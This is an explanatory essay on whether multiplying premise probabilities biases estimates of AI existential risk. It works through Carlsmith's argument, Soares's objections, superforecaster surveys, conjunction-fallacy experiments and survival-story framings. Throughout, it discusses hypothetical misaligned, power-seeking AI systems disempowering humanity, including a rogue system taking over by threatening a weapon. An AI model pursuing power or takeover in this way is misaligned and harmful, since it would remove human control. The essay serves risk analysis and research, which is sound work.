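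Harms would replace the five stages with two: people might not build superintelligence, and if they do, it might be fine. Bentham's Bulldog's numbers imply a 97% chance that superintelligence would be fine if people built it. The same kind of check led Carlsmith to reject his 92%. Bentham's Bulldog might accept the 97%, but anyone who finds it surprising should reconsider the separate stages.

### Carlsmith's chain with the first two premises granted

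If a reader grants Carlsmith's first two premises, that APS systems are feasible and that the incentives to build them are strong, his 2021 figures for the remaining four premises give 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or 9.9%. This rise from 5.1% doesn't show that the original estimate was wrong. Carlsmith compares such cases to a boat on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and, if there is one, a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill you. Your risk of death is 8%, and you should expect it to rise to 10% when you pass the place where a sign would have told you that there was no waterfall.

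His later figures already assume that the first two premises are true, so learning that they are true is no reason to change those figures, although how they came true might be. Like Silver's 25% for Trump's last two stages, the 9.9% for the remaining premises averages over better and worse ways of getting that far, which limits how often a large increase should happen. On his 2021 figures, there was at most a 20% chance that someone who saw the first two premises come true would then reasonably put the rest at 50% or more. A reader who has reached 50% should be able to say what was worse than expected, or else conclude that the 2021 figures were too low.

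Recent evidence bears on some parts of the two premises more than others. Harms, writing about ten years after Yudkowsky named the multiple-stage fallacy, describes chatbots as "getting more and more agentic by the day" and suspects that some companies will push for agents that are as effective as possible. This supports the incentives premise and the planning part of the timelines premise. But Harms thought language models were not yet very strategic or aware of their situation, though they were rapidly becoming more so. Carlsmith's argument requires systems that understand what they would gain from power, so commercial demand for agents is not enough to establish the timelines premise. That demand is also very weak evidence about how hard alignment is.

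Carlsmith gives an 80% probability to the premise that there will be strong incentives to build APS systems. In one online exchange, a critic mocked him for giving only an 80% chance that anyone would even try to build agentic AI. Another participant replied that this misstated the premise, since it requires strong incentives and APS systems are a much narrower class than agentic AI. The critic accepted the correction.

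The participant who had made it would still have given the premise about 90%, and later considered 95%. Their remaining doubt was that some other kind of AI might be more useful by the time anyone can build APS systems. Someone else offered to bet on a higher figure and suggested spending of more than $1 billion a year as the test. They had trouble imagining any reasonable definition that had not already been met.

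Agents with great commercial value would count strongly against the part of Carlsmith's main reason for doubt that concerns planning, but not the part that concerns strategic awareness. He also uses "incentives" broadly. If people want tables and the only tables anyone can make are flammable, he says there are incentives to make flammable tables. By the same reasoning, there can be incentives to build systems with strategic awareness even if customers don't want it, as long as it comes with abilities they do want. Both points suggest that his 80% estimate was somewhat low, but he never says how strong an incentive has to be.

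The 80% estimate affects the total less than you might expect from the argument about it. Raising it to 95% increases the total only from 5.1% to 6.1%, and raising it to 100% gives 6.4%.

Learning that the first two premises are true could also change the probabilities of the later ones, because it is evidence about whose model to trust. Soares's quick figures for the six premises were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%. A reader might assume that either Carlsmith's or Soares's figures are right, and start with 90% confidence in Carlsmith's and 10% in Soares's. Carlsmith gave the first two premises a joint probability of 52%, and Soares gave them 85%, so if both come true, the reader's confidence in Soares's figures should rise from 10% to 15%.

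| Premises known to be true | Confidence in Soares's figures | Probability of the remaining premises | The same, on Carlsmith's figures alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 11.5% | 5.1% |
| First two | 15% | 21% | 9.9% |
| First four | 37% | 59% | 38% |

A reader who granted the first two premises but left their confidence in Soares at 10% would give the remaining premises a joint probability of 17% instead of 21%. Making the same mistake after granting the first four would give 44% instead of 59%. The second error is much larger because Soares and Carlsmith disagree far more about the third and fourth premises, to which Soares gives a joint probability of 86% and Carlsmith gives 26%. To avoid the larger error in advance, a reader would have to imagine a world in which alignment has proved hard and misaligned systems have done a trillion dollars of damage, and then work out how much more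 to believe Soares.

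## Whether more premises push the answer down

A long list of premises could produce a low answer even if people update properly on each earlier premise, because many people dislike giving any claim a probability near 100%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares argues that someone who tries to look "reasonably uncertain" about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the steps are about. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three.

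Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures, and Soares found it striking that it is so close to their geometric mean, 4.4%. This is a weak reason for suspicion, because Carlsmith made his argument once with six premises and once with three, and got about 5% both times. If the number of premises determined the answer, he should have got 1.6% with six and 12.5% with three.

The charge is more plausible if we drop the 50% and suppose only that people have a ceiling, a probability above which they feel overconfident. The table gives the highest answer someone with a given ceiling can reach.

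| Ceiling for each step | 3 steps | 6 steps | 10 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.000006% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 11% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 60% | 29% |
| 99% | 97% | 94% | 90% | 79% |

Capping each step's probability at 95% hardly matters with three steps, since their product can still reach 86%. With 24 steps, as in the fictional dialogue about sub-claims, the product can't exceed 29%.

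The probability of an outcome can't depend on how many steps someone uses to describe it. If a premise deserves 40% and we split it into two equally doubtful parts, each part should get 63%, because 0.63 × 0.63 is about 0.40. Four parts should get 80% each, and eight should get 89%. Soares's standard for a good estimate follows from this. The later conditional probabilities should be extreme enough that splitting the argument further would not lower the total. If splitting a premise does lower someone's total, at least one of the two estimates is wrong, though it could be the one with fewer premises.

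### The same person's answers in different forms

The best evidence on whether more premises lower an estimate would come from people who estimate the same risk once with few premises and once with many, without knowing their first answer when they give the second. Nobody seems to have run that experiment on AI risk, but three people have given estimates in more than one form.

| | Shorter form | Six premises |
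|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 4.6% (three premises) | 5.1% |
| Soares | 77% (three premises) | 69% |
| Garfinkel | about 2% (direct guess) | 0.4% |

Carlsmith's three premises are that APS systems become feasible by 2070 (65%), that aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would want to deploy (35%), and that misaligned systems then cause an existential catastrophe (20%). His average probability per premise is 36% in this version, compared with 61% in the six-premise version, so he lowered his figures by about as much as he needed to keep the total steady. But he says he tried to make his probabilities agree across the different versions, and that he had grown used to thinking in terms of the six premises. The match is therefore little evidence of what he would have estimated if he had started with three.

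Soares gave 85%, 95% and 95% for Carlsmith's three premises. He guessed that using six premises would lower his overall probability, and then chose six figures off the cuff to test this. He kept the timelines premise at 85%, but each 95% fell to about 90% when he split it up. The 95% for alignment difficulty became 100% for incentives and 90% for alignment difficulty, and the 95% for the final premise became 95%, 95% and 100%.

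Rounding may explain part of this. Soares chose figures to the nearest 5%, so he had to round a step that he would have put at 98% to either 95% or 100%. The effect on his total is modest, though his implied chance of avoiding catastrophe rose from 23% to 31%. Soares also knew about the problem, expected it and was looking for it, yet still gave inconsistent answers, which is a little awkward for his critics.

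Garfinkel's gap is much larger. All three cases are consistent with the charge that more premises push the answer down, but none shows which form of the estimate was closer to the truth. They also come from people who knew the subject well and had very different views of it.

### The superforecasters' answers

A larger set of answers comes from Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests). It asked them to review Carlsmith's report and put probabilities on his six premises. They answered alone, discussed the questions as a group, and gave final answers in May 2023.

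| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters' medians give the first three premises a joint probability of 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. Their total is low mainly because they gave disempowerment only a 5% chance, even after misaligned systems had done a trillion dollars of damage. That looks like a real disagreement about how the world would respond, since a group giving each step a middling probability to seem reasonable would not have chosen a number that low.

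One forecaster gave the six premises probabilities of 80%, 90%, 37.5%, 37.5%, 0.1% and 0.1%, which multiply to about 1 in 10 million. Soares gave the same premises different probabilities and got 69%. The number of premises therefore does not determine the answer, though it could still pull everyone's answer down somewhat. The objection is that people are reluctant to give probabilities near 100%, and a forecaster who is willing to say 0.1% may still be unwilling to say 99.9%.

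Multiplying the six medians gives 0.2%, a fifth of the median total. This gap is not evidence of the multiple-stage fallacy, because the product of the medians doesn't have to be close to anyone's estimate. Suppose one person gives two premises 100% and 10%, another gives them 10% and 100%, and a third gives both 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%. But the three people's own products are 10%, 10% and 1%, and the median of those is 10%.

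The superforecasters also answered questions that did not use the six premises. They gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance that loss of control over it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. To compare this with their 1%, suppose every catastrophe covered by the six premises would require AGI by 2070. The 1% then becomes 2.5% given AGI, less than half of the 6%. Using the product of the medians instead of the 1% gives 0.5% given AGI, a twelfth of the 6%.

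The direction of the difference fits Soares's charge, but the two questions also differ in ways that should make the direct answer higher. The direct question allows another 130 years for the catastrophe to happen and doesn't require every premise on Carlsmith's list. The forecasters also seem to have used a stricter threshold for AGI than for APS systems, since they gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070 and APS systems 80%, and more capable systems might well be more dangerous. These changes in wording and date could explain the entire difference between 2.5% and 6%.

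Other direct forecasts suggest that superforecasters would have given low figures even without multiplying premises. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 88 of them estimated the risk of human extinction from AI without a list of premises. Their median was 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100, below the 1% by 2070 that the other group reached with six premises. Extinction is a narrower outcome than permanent disempowerment, which explains some of the difference. The experts in the same tournament gave 3% for extinction by 2100, so superforecasters gave lower figures than specialists even when neither group multiplied premises.

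Good Judgment's survey also asked each forecaster whether, and in which direction, the product of their six answers differed from the probability they would have given directly for the same outcome. This is the right comparison because it holds the wording and the date fixed. The published medians do not include the answers to this question.

### Experiments on combined events

Psychologists have found several errors people make in judging the probability of combined events. Some of these errors make direct guesses too high, while others could make a multi-premise estimate too low.

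In an early experiment that Maya Bar-Hillel reported in 1973, people chose which of two events to bet on. One was drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. The other was drawing red seven times in a row from a bag in which 90% were red, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred the seven draws, though the chance of success is only 0.9⁷, or 48%. When the alternative to the single draw was getting at least one red in seven tries from a bag with 10% red, most preferred the single draw, though the chance of at least one red is 52%.

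People therefore seem to overrate the chance that several likely events will all happen, perhaps because they focus on the 90%. So a direct guess about a catastrophe that needs many things to go wrong may be too high, and multiplying would correct it. This affects how to read Garfinkel's answers, because Bar-Hillel's result would lead us to expect a direct guess above the product even if the product were right. But the people in the experiment knew the exact probability of each draw, and the draws were independent. Nobody knows the corresponding figures for AI, and the experiment did not test whether people choose such figures well.

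In their 1983 paper on the conjunction fallacy, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman also found that adding a condition can raise people's probability estimates. In their best-known example, 85% of a group of students judged a woman described as a committed former student activist more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. In an experiment closer to the present subject, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The geometric means of their estimates were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for both events together.

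The invasion supplied a reason for the break in relations, so adding it made the story more convincing even though it also made the story less probable. Detailed stories about AI takeovers could raise a reader's direct guess in the same way. They might even raise a multi-premise estimate, if they make each step seem to follow from the last.

The error is common, but its frequency depends on how the question is asked. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 65% of participants estimated that a higher percentage of men were over 55 and had had a heart attack than had had a heart attack. When asked how many men out of 100 fell into each group, only 25% made the mistake. In a 2021 replication, Subramanya Chandrashekar and colleagues found that asking for frequencies did not eliminate the error. Writing out the steps and multiplying their probabilities prevents it, because the product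 cannot exceed any of its factors.

Studies of lists give more support to Soares. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a *fault tree*, a branching diagram of the reasons why a car might not start. They asked how many out of 100 failures would come from each branch, including one for "all other problems". People who saw the full diagram put about 8% in this last branch. Others saw a diagram that left out the starting system, the ignition and vandalism, which the first group had given a total of 39%. This second group should have put about 47% under "all other problems", but they put only 14% there.

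If this applies to a list of premises, people will give too little weight to any route to catastrophe that the list omits, and their estimate will be too low. They will make the opposite error if the list omits ways to prevent the catastrophe. The same study found that splitting one branch of the tree in two increased the share of failures that people assigned to it. This is close to Yudkowsky's complaint about the 24 ways cryonics might fail.

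Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general theory of such effects in 1994. They asked one group of Stanford students for the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States was from natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. A second group gave separate probabilities for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, and these added up to 73%. The corresponding figures for unnatural causes were 32% and 53%. *Unpacking* a possibility into named parts made it seem more probable, apparently because the parts reminded students of examples that the general description did not.

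Carlsmith's argument has six premises, and if any of them is false, the catastrophe it describes does not happen. On his numbers, there is a 35% chance that APS systems do not become feasible in time, a 13% chance that they do but the incentives to build them are weak, a 31% chance that the alignment premise is the first to fail, and about a 16% chance that one of the other three is. Together these give a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe, unpacked into six parts. If unpacking inflates that total, it must lower the probability of catastrophe by the same number of percentage points. A ten-point reduction would turn a risk of 15% into 5%, a much larger relative change than from 60% to 50%.

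This is the most direct experimental support for the charge, though the same effect can also push estimates up. Someone who lists many separate ways AI could kill everyone unpacks the catastrophe, and should expect a total that is too high. But Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that unpacking a category into unusual examples could make the whole category seem *less* likely. The effect of a list of premises therefore depends on whether its items suggest strong or weak reasons for optimism.

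A change in the answer also doesn't show that the first answer was better. More than 90% of deaths in the United States were from natural causes, so unpacking moved the students' estimate for natural causes closer to the truth and their estimate for unnatural causes further from it.

### Whether splitting a question improves accuracy

Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong tested decomposition more directly, on questions with known answers. In experiments reported in 1994, they had 280 people estimate unfamiliar quantities, either directly or by estimating several components and combining them. Decomposition helped when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it, but it often made estimates of other quantities worse.

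Breaking an estimate into parts helps with extreme and uncertain quantities because people are bad at guessing very large numbers, and they can replace one such number with several that they know more about. This reason doesn't carry over well to AI catastrophe, whose components are no more familiar than the whole. Nobody has experience of how often a trillion-dollar failure leads to disempowerment.

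The evidence for decomposition is weaker when people have to give a range of uncertainty as well as a best guess. Max Henrion, Gregory Fischer and Theresa Mullin compared direct and decomposed probability distributions in 1993 and found that decomposition brought no clear gain in accuracy or calibration (how often the truth falls within the ranges people give). These studies don't justify a general rule in favour of either method. They also don't establish how accurately people estimate a chain of conditional probabilities for events that have never happened, which is the question that matters most here.

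### A ten-step estimate of transformative AGI

The effect of a longer chain is easiest to examine in an estimate of AI timelines. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied ten conditional probabilities and got 0.4%. They define *transformative AGI* as AI that can do nearly all human work, including physical work, at human cost or less, which they put at $25 an hour. This is much more demanding than Carlsmith's definition of APS systems, so their 0.4% does not conflict directly with his 65%.

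| Step, by 2043 | Probability, given the steps above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| A way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Massive growth in chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.7% |
| No derailment by delays that AI itself causes | 90% | 0.7% |
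| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.5% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.4% |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% | 0.4% |

They anticipated this objection, writing that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They defend theirs by arguing that its steps are general enough to cover the different routes to transformative AGI, and that their probabilities are truly conditional. For example, they expect much faster construction of chip factories and power plants in a world on track for transformative AGI than they would otherwise predict.

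Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also report that their result was much lower than their intuition, another case in which the longer form gave the lower answer. They chose to trust the product, invited readers to substitute their own numbers, and predicted that few would get above 10%. With ten steps, reaching 10% takes an average of 79% per step, and reaching 50% takes 93%. They take the difficulty of justifying such figures as a sign that the odds are low. Soares would say the figures feel unreasonable only because there are ten of them.

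However, their estimates are not all middling. Learning speed and running costs, at 40% and 16%, together reduce the total by a factor of 16. If both were certain, the other eight steps would give 6.2%. The five derailments together reduce the total by a factor of only 2.7, so removing them, which would halve the list, would raise the answer only to 1.1%. The dispute is therefore mostly about the technical steps rather than the length of the list.

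The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano mainly objected that not all the steps are required. Better algorithms and cheaper computers can substitute for each other. Christiano compared the estimate to giving a 1 in 32 chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above its average, because each quantity has an even chance of being above its own average. The correct answer is 1 in 2 if the quantities are symmetrically distributed, since a high value for one can offset a low value for another.

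Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had multiplied conditional probabilities, and that some of their unconditional figures would have been far lower. This does not address the objection. Conditional probabilities would give the correct chance that all five quantities are above average, but the sum can be high even when some of them are not. Christiano withdrew part of the criticism because the paper allows for algorithms much more efficient than the brain when it estimates running costs. But that allowance made it harder to see what the separate 60% for algorithms was supposed to measure.

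Another commenter objected to one of the derailments, the 30% chance that war prevents transformative AGI by 2043. That figure is based largely on the risk that an invasion of Taiwan would cut off the supply of advanced chips. But the step before the derailments assumes that chip production has expanded massively, and much of that expansion would presumably happen elsewhere. Sanders called this a great criticism and accepted that the figure might be too closely tied to where factories are today. This is a clear case of under-updating by people who had warned themselves against it, but it makes little difference to the total. Even reducing the risk from war to zero would raise the estimate only from 0.4% to 0.6%.

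Writing a probability as conditional does not guarantee that the estimator had one definite condition in mind throughout. The same commenter noticed that "given the earlier steps" could mean two things. If it meant that the five technical steps had happened, they would probably have been completed only shortly before 2043, leaving little time for a derailment. If it meant only that the world was *on track* for those steps, some of the reasoning did not fit, because it seemed to assume that AGI already existed, for example in the paper's discussion of pandemics that AI might help to create. Sanders replied that the derailments are conditional on the world being on track, and that AGI would probably exist in most such worlds.

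The list also includes five events that could derail progress toward AGI but none that could put it back on track. The commenter suggested three: an international race to build AGI, an expensive AGI that makes key scientific discoveries, and an economic boom. If each has a 5% chance of putting progress back on track, the chance that at least one does is 14%, and the estimate rises from 0.4% to about 14%. At 1% each, it rises to about 3%. Sanders agreed that including such events gives much higher numbers and said it was "very reasonable to do so".

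The 14% is probably too high, as the commenter acknowledged. If the world is unlikely to be on track, it may be decades behind, and a boom or a race would have to make up all of that time. Still, when a product is as small as 0.4%, a possibility that the estimator considered too minor to list can easily be more likely than that. Adding steps makes this worse, because the product shrinks while the probabilities of the omitted possibilities stay the same.

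By late 2026, AI systems can do many programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. These results make the 60% estimate for the algorithms look low, and AI already does some kinds of expert work for far less than $25 an hour. But the running-cost step is about AI that can do nearly everything people do, so doing some tasks cheaply does not settle it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that AI would learn quickly where practice is slow and mistakes have serious consequences, as in driving a car or teaching children to swim. Success in mathematics and programming is weak evidence against that doubt, because a computer can check many answers in those fields quickly.

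Someone who now considers the first three steps certain, but keeps the other seven figures, would get a 10.4% probability of transformative AGI by 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave those three steps a joint probability of 3.8%, so a reader who considers them certain only three years later also has reason to suspect that the remaining figures may be too low. Robots, factories and power plants could still take more than 17 years, and progress in software alone would not prove Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrong about that.

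## Catastrophe when a premise is false, and survival as a chain of requirements

Paul Christiano objected to the ten-step estimate of AGI timelines because not every step was required. The same objection applies to Carlsmith's list, because AI systems could still cause a catastrophe if one of his premises were false. Other routes to catastrophe can only add to the risk, so if his six numbers are right, 5.1% is a lower bound. Carlsmith makes this point in his report.

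### The missing term

The full formula is

P(catastrophe) = P(all premises true) + P(at least one premise false) × q

where q is the probability of catastrophe given that at least one premise is false. (If all six of Carlsmith's premises are true, a catastrophe is certain, because the sixth says that humanity's disempowerment is one. A list without such a premise would need another factor in the first term.) On his figures, there is a 94.9% chance that at least one premise is false, so even a small q makes a difference.

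| q | Total risk | Share of the total from other routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.1% | 0% |
| 1% | 6.1% | 16% |
| 2% | 7.0% | 27% |
| 5.4% | 10.3% | 50% |
| 10% | 14.6% | 65% |

Carlsmith wrote that he would probably add "a percentage point or two" to his total for such cases, which implies a q of about 1% to 2%. He called the adjustment especially unprincipled.

The same q matters much less when the product is already high. Soares's three figures multiply to 77%, so a q of 10% would add only 2.3 points. It matters far more for the superforecaster whose six answers multiplied to about 1 in 10 million. If that forecaster put the chance of catastrophe given a false premise at just 1 in 1,000, the total would also be about 1 in 1,000, ten thousand times the product.

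Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply the same formula to the possibility that the argument behind an estimate is flawed. In their example, a scientific report puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is unsound, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The reader should then put the chance of disaster at just over one in a million, a thousand times the published figure. Ord and colleagues conclude from journal retraction rates that 1 in 1,000 is, if anything, too low for the chance of a serious flaw.

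Allowing for catastrophe when a premise is false can only raise an estimate. Allowing for a flaw in the argument itself raises a very low estimate, because almost any other figure would be higher, but lowers a very high one. For example, a reader might accept Soares's 77% if his way of thinking about AI is right, but see a 20% chance that the whole approach is mistaken and put the risk in that case at 5%. The reader's total would be about 63%.

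### How much risk the other routes carry

The value of q is an average over very different cases. Six premises can be true or false in 64 combinations, 63 of which include at least one false premise. But sorting these cases by the first premise that fails is enough.

| First false premise | Probability on Carlsmith's figures | How power-seeking AI could still cause a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 35% | Systems that fall short of the APS definition seek power anyway |
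| Incentives | 13% | People build misaligned APS systems for another reason, such as scientific curiosity |
| Alignment difficulty | 31.2% | Someone deploys an unattractive system by accident, or people fail at an easy problem |
| High-impact failures | 7.3% | AI systems take control without first doing a trillion dollars of damage |
| Disempowerment | 8.1% | Almost no way |
| Catastrophe | 0.3% | No way, since the disempowerment is not a catastrophe |

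Carlsmith thinks nearly any story of an AI takeover includes the damage and the disempowerment, and that his timelines premise is nearly required too. That leaves the cases where the incentives or alignment-difficulty premise is false, which have a combined probability of 44%. If his extra percentage point or two comes entirely from those cases, his estimate implies a risk of about 2% to 5% in them. He told Soares that he did not think other routes came close to making up half the risk, and he wrote in the report that he would feel much less worried if he learned that a premise was false.

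The 2023 LessWrong analysis *Multiple stages of fallacy* agrees with him. It claims that people who complain about multi-premise estimates usually overemphasize other routes to catastrophe and underemphasize correlation between the premises. It allows one exception, which concerns alignment difficulty. Humanity might lose control to a large network of individually aligned AI systems because the network as a whole behaves like an agent with its own aims.

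In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares puts some extra probability on catastrophes that don't quite satisfy all the premises. When asked for examples, he mainly gave accidental deployment, but he also included a general category of surprising cases that violate one clause or another.

Near misses of this kind matter because a premise can be false while the danger it describes remains. Carlsmith's third premise requires aligned systems to be *much* harder to build. But Soares thinks that for everyone to die, alignment only has to be too hard to finish in the time between the first sufficiently capable system and the first careless deployment.

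If a tenth of the 31.2% for alignment difficulty consisted of near misses, and Carlsmith's last three figures (65%, 40% and 95%) applied to them unchanged, they would add 0.8 points to the total. If half were near misses, they would add 3.9 points and raise the total from 5.1% to 9.0%. Carlsmith's low q therefore depends on alignment being comfortably manageable in most of the worlds where the premise is false. Looser wording would reduce the probability of catastrophe that the estimate misses, but he already considers his premises too loose for a prediction market.

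### Other routes and other outcomes

Some scenarios that people offer as other routes lead to a different outcome. Harms names several dangers that the five stages used by Bentham's Bulldog leave out. Someone might use an obedient superintelligence to commit an atrocity. People might lose power gradually, or give up much of what makes them human to compete with AI. There are also unknown causes, since nobody should expect to have listed every way of losing control.

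Misuse does not belong in q if the question is about *misaligned* AI. Carlsmith explicitly excludes cases in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people. Bentham's Bulldog estimates misuse separately, at 8%. Together with his 2.6% for misalignment, that makes between 10% and 11%, so anyone who quotes 2.6% as his figure for AI catastrophe leaves out about three-quarters of the risk he sees. Harms replies that people deciding whether to build superintelligence should care about both. That is right, but it is a reason to ask a broader question and does not show that the answer to the narrower one was too low.

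Gradual disempowerment is harder to classify. If many misaligned systems slowly gain control of the economy, Carlsmith's argument covers it, provided they do enough damage along the way. He notes that such systems might gain power largely by peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services, in which case the trillion dollars of damage might never occur unless the loss of control itself counts as damage. But people could also hand over their decisions to AI systems that never sought power, and Sienicki and Sienicki describe how this growing dependence could end in a permanent loss of human influence without any acute disaster. Their product of two factors starts from a civilisation-scale catastrophe, so they add a separate term for existential outcomes that happen without one, since leaving it out would assume that it is zero.

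Ignoring the deadline can cause a related mistake. If APS systems first become feasible in 2080 and destroy humanity in 2085, the timelines premise is false and a catastrophe still occurs, but not by 2070. Someone who includes such cases in q is no longer estimating the risk of catastrophe by 2070.

One of Harms's examples does count as another route to the same outcome. Even if ordinary training succeeds and the vast majority of superintelligent systems are aligned, a single rogue system might still take over by threatening to release a weapon that could kill everyone. In the second stage, Bentham's Bulldog treats successful training as ending the danger, which is true only if the aligned systems can defend against the rest.

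### Soares's reversal

Carlsmith's appendix restates his argument as a list of six ways that things could turn out fine. He did this because readers may think it virtuous to be sceptical of any claim, and so give low probabilities to whatever he asks them about.

This did not satisfy Soares, because the positive version has the same structure as the original. Survival still needs only one item on the list to be true, while catastrophe needs every item to go wrong. Someone who gives each of the six an even chance will get 1/64 for catastrophe and 63/64 for survival under either wording. Soares wanted to see survival treated as the outcome that needs everything to go right. He offered this example, with numbers that he said were not his own:

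| What humanity needs in order to be alive in 2070 | Illustrative probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| At least 20 years to prepare | 50% | 50% |
| A fairly easy alignment problem | 75% | 37.5% |
| A research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it | 60% | 22.5% |

None of these three figures seems pessimistic, yet together they leave a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Soares worries that Carlsmith's estimate was low mainly because he chose to treat catastrophe, rather than survival, as the outcome with many requirements.

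Carlsmith found the example helpful but answered that everything depends on whether humanity really needs all three. There is surely some chance of surviving if AI arrives within 20 years, and a research community that isn't especially competent might still solve an easy problem. This is the same objection that Soares makes to Carlsmith's own list, that the outcome can happen without every item on it, and it has the same remedy. If humanity certainly survives when all three conditions hold, and has a 50% chance when at least one is missing, then

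P(survival) = 0.225 × 1 + 0.775 × 0.50 = 0.61

or 61%, nearly three times the product.

The first term is also generous, because it treats the three conditions as sufficient for survival, while Soares presented them as necessary. A competent research culture with 20 years and an easy problem could still fail through bad luck. If the chance of survival with all three conditions were 80%, the total chance of survival would fall from 61% to 57%.

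Carlsmith's premises together guarantee a catastrophe, so the product of their probabilities is a lower bound on the risk. If Soares's conditions are all necessary for survival, their product is an upper bound on the chance of survival. If they are only helpful, their product is neither an upper nor a lower bound, and it needs both of the corrections above before anyone can compare it with Carlsmith's.

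### Why the two framings should agree

Survival here means that the catastrophe does not happen, so a person's probabilities for the two must add up to 100%. This holds whichever one the person splits into parts, as long as the calculation includes the cases in which a premise is false. Suppose somebody fills in Carlsmith's list, adds a q of 2%, and gets a 7% chance of catastrophe. The same person then works through Soares's list, allows a 50% chance of survival when a condition is not met, and gets a 61% chance of survival. The two answers add up to only 68%, so at least one of them is too low.

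We can't tell from the gap which one, and splitting the difference would be arbitrary. To keep both the 7% and the three figures on Soares's list, this person would have to believe that humanity has a 91% chance of survival even when it lacks at least one of the three conditions. An optimist might accept that, reasoning that people can correct mistakes as they go. Someone who finds 91% absurd has learned that either the 7% or the three figures were too low.

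The philosopher Leonard Dung, responding to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), suggests using the two approaches as a check on each other. Their paper, *AI Survival Stories*, estimates the risk by describing four ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers could keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity could ban the research. If neither happens, powerful AI systems might have goals that stop them from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the ones that don't. The probability of catastrophe is the chance that all four survival stories fail, which the paper calculates with the chain rule.

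If the list leaves out a way of surviving, the estimate will be too high. Dung's example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some or all of them misaligned, in which none can seize control because the others would stop it. Dung argues that adding a fifth story called "anything else" would not fix this, because nobody can put a sensible probability on scenarios they have not thought of. Dung therefore treats the estimate from the survival stories as an upper bound on the risk and estimates from arguments like Carlsmith's as a lower bound. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

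In a reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their method gives an upper bound and are happy to add Dung's scenario, but they doubt that the overestimate is large. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by considering illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter. The list will leave out some possible reasons for staying away, but they think it would be odd if the friend stayed away for one of those. This comparison assumes too much, because people know the usual reasons for missing parties from seeing many guests miss them, and nobody has watched a civilisation survive the arrival of powerful AI.

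Dung's test is useful only if the estimates concern the same outcome and the conditional probabilities are right. Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years and count a severe loss of human autonomy as well as extinction, so a risk above Carlsmith's would not be surprising. Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6% has the form of an upper bound, since an unlisted safeguard could only lower it, but the true risk could easily be higher if he was too confident in the listed safeguards.

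Survival stories also don't meet Soares's objection. Any one of the four is enough to save humanity, so catastrophe still requires all four to fail. The argument that Cappelen and colleagues start from has just two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that it will then destroy humanity. Even odds on each premise would give a 25% risk, while even odds on the failure of each of the four stories would give 6.25%. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that someone with no view either way should arrive at a higher risk than they might first think, because of how the four layers of safety are related. Grossi also stresses uncertainty about what the possibilities are, which remains whichever list of possibilities is used.

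### Avoiding disaster or reaching safety

The forecaster Eli Lifland, whose figures for Carlsmith's six premises multiply to 30%, made a complaint similar to Soares's. Carlsmith estimates how likely AI systems are to disempower humanity. Lifland would rather estimate how likely humanity is to reach a state in which such a catastrophe has become extremely unlikely. Board game players often think this way, aiming for a position from which they can expect to win instead of just trying not to lose on the next turn.

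Lifland agrees that the original framing should technically be fine, but expects it to mislead people. Someone reading Carlsmith's premises will probably imagine one AI system, or one group of systems, trying to take over. But lasting safety requires that *no* developer deploys a system that succeeds in taking over, including developers who only become able to build one later.

Suppose 20 developers can eventually build dangerous systems, and each has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If those chances are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe is 64%. If all 20 use the same alignment method, which either works for everyone or fails for everyone, the probability is only 5%. A reader who pictures a single developer will therefore get the right answer only in the second case. Carlsmith points out that the ease of alignment is a shared factor of this kind, but also warns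 that developers will differ in how careful they are.

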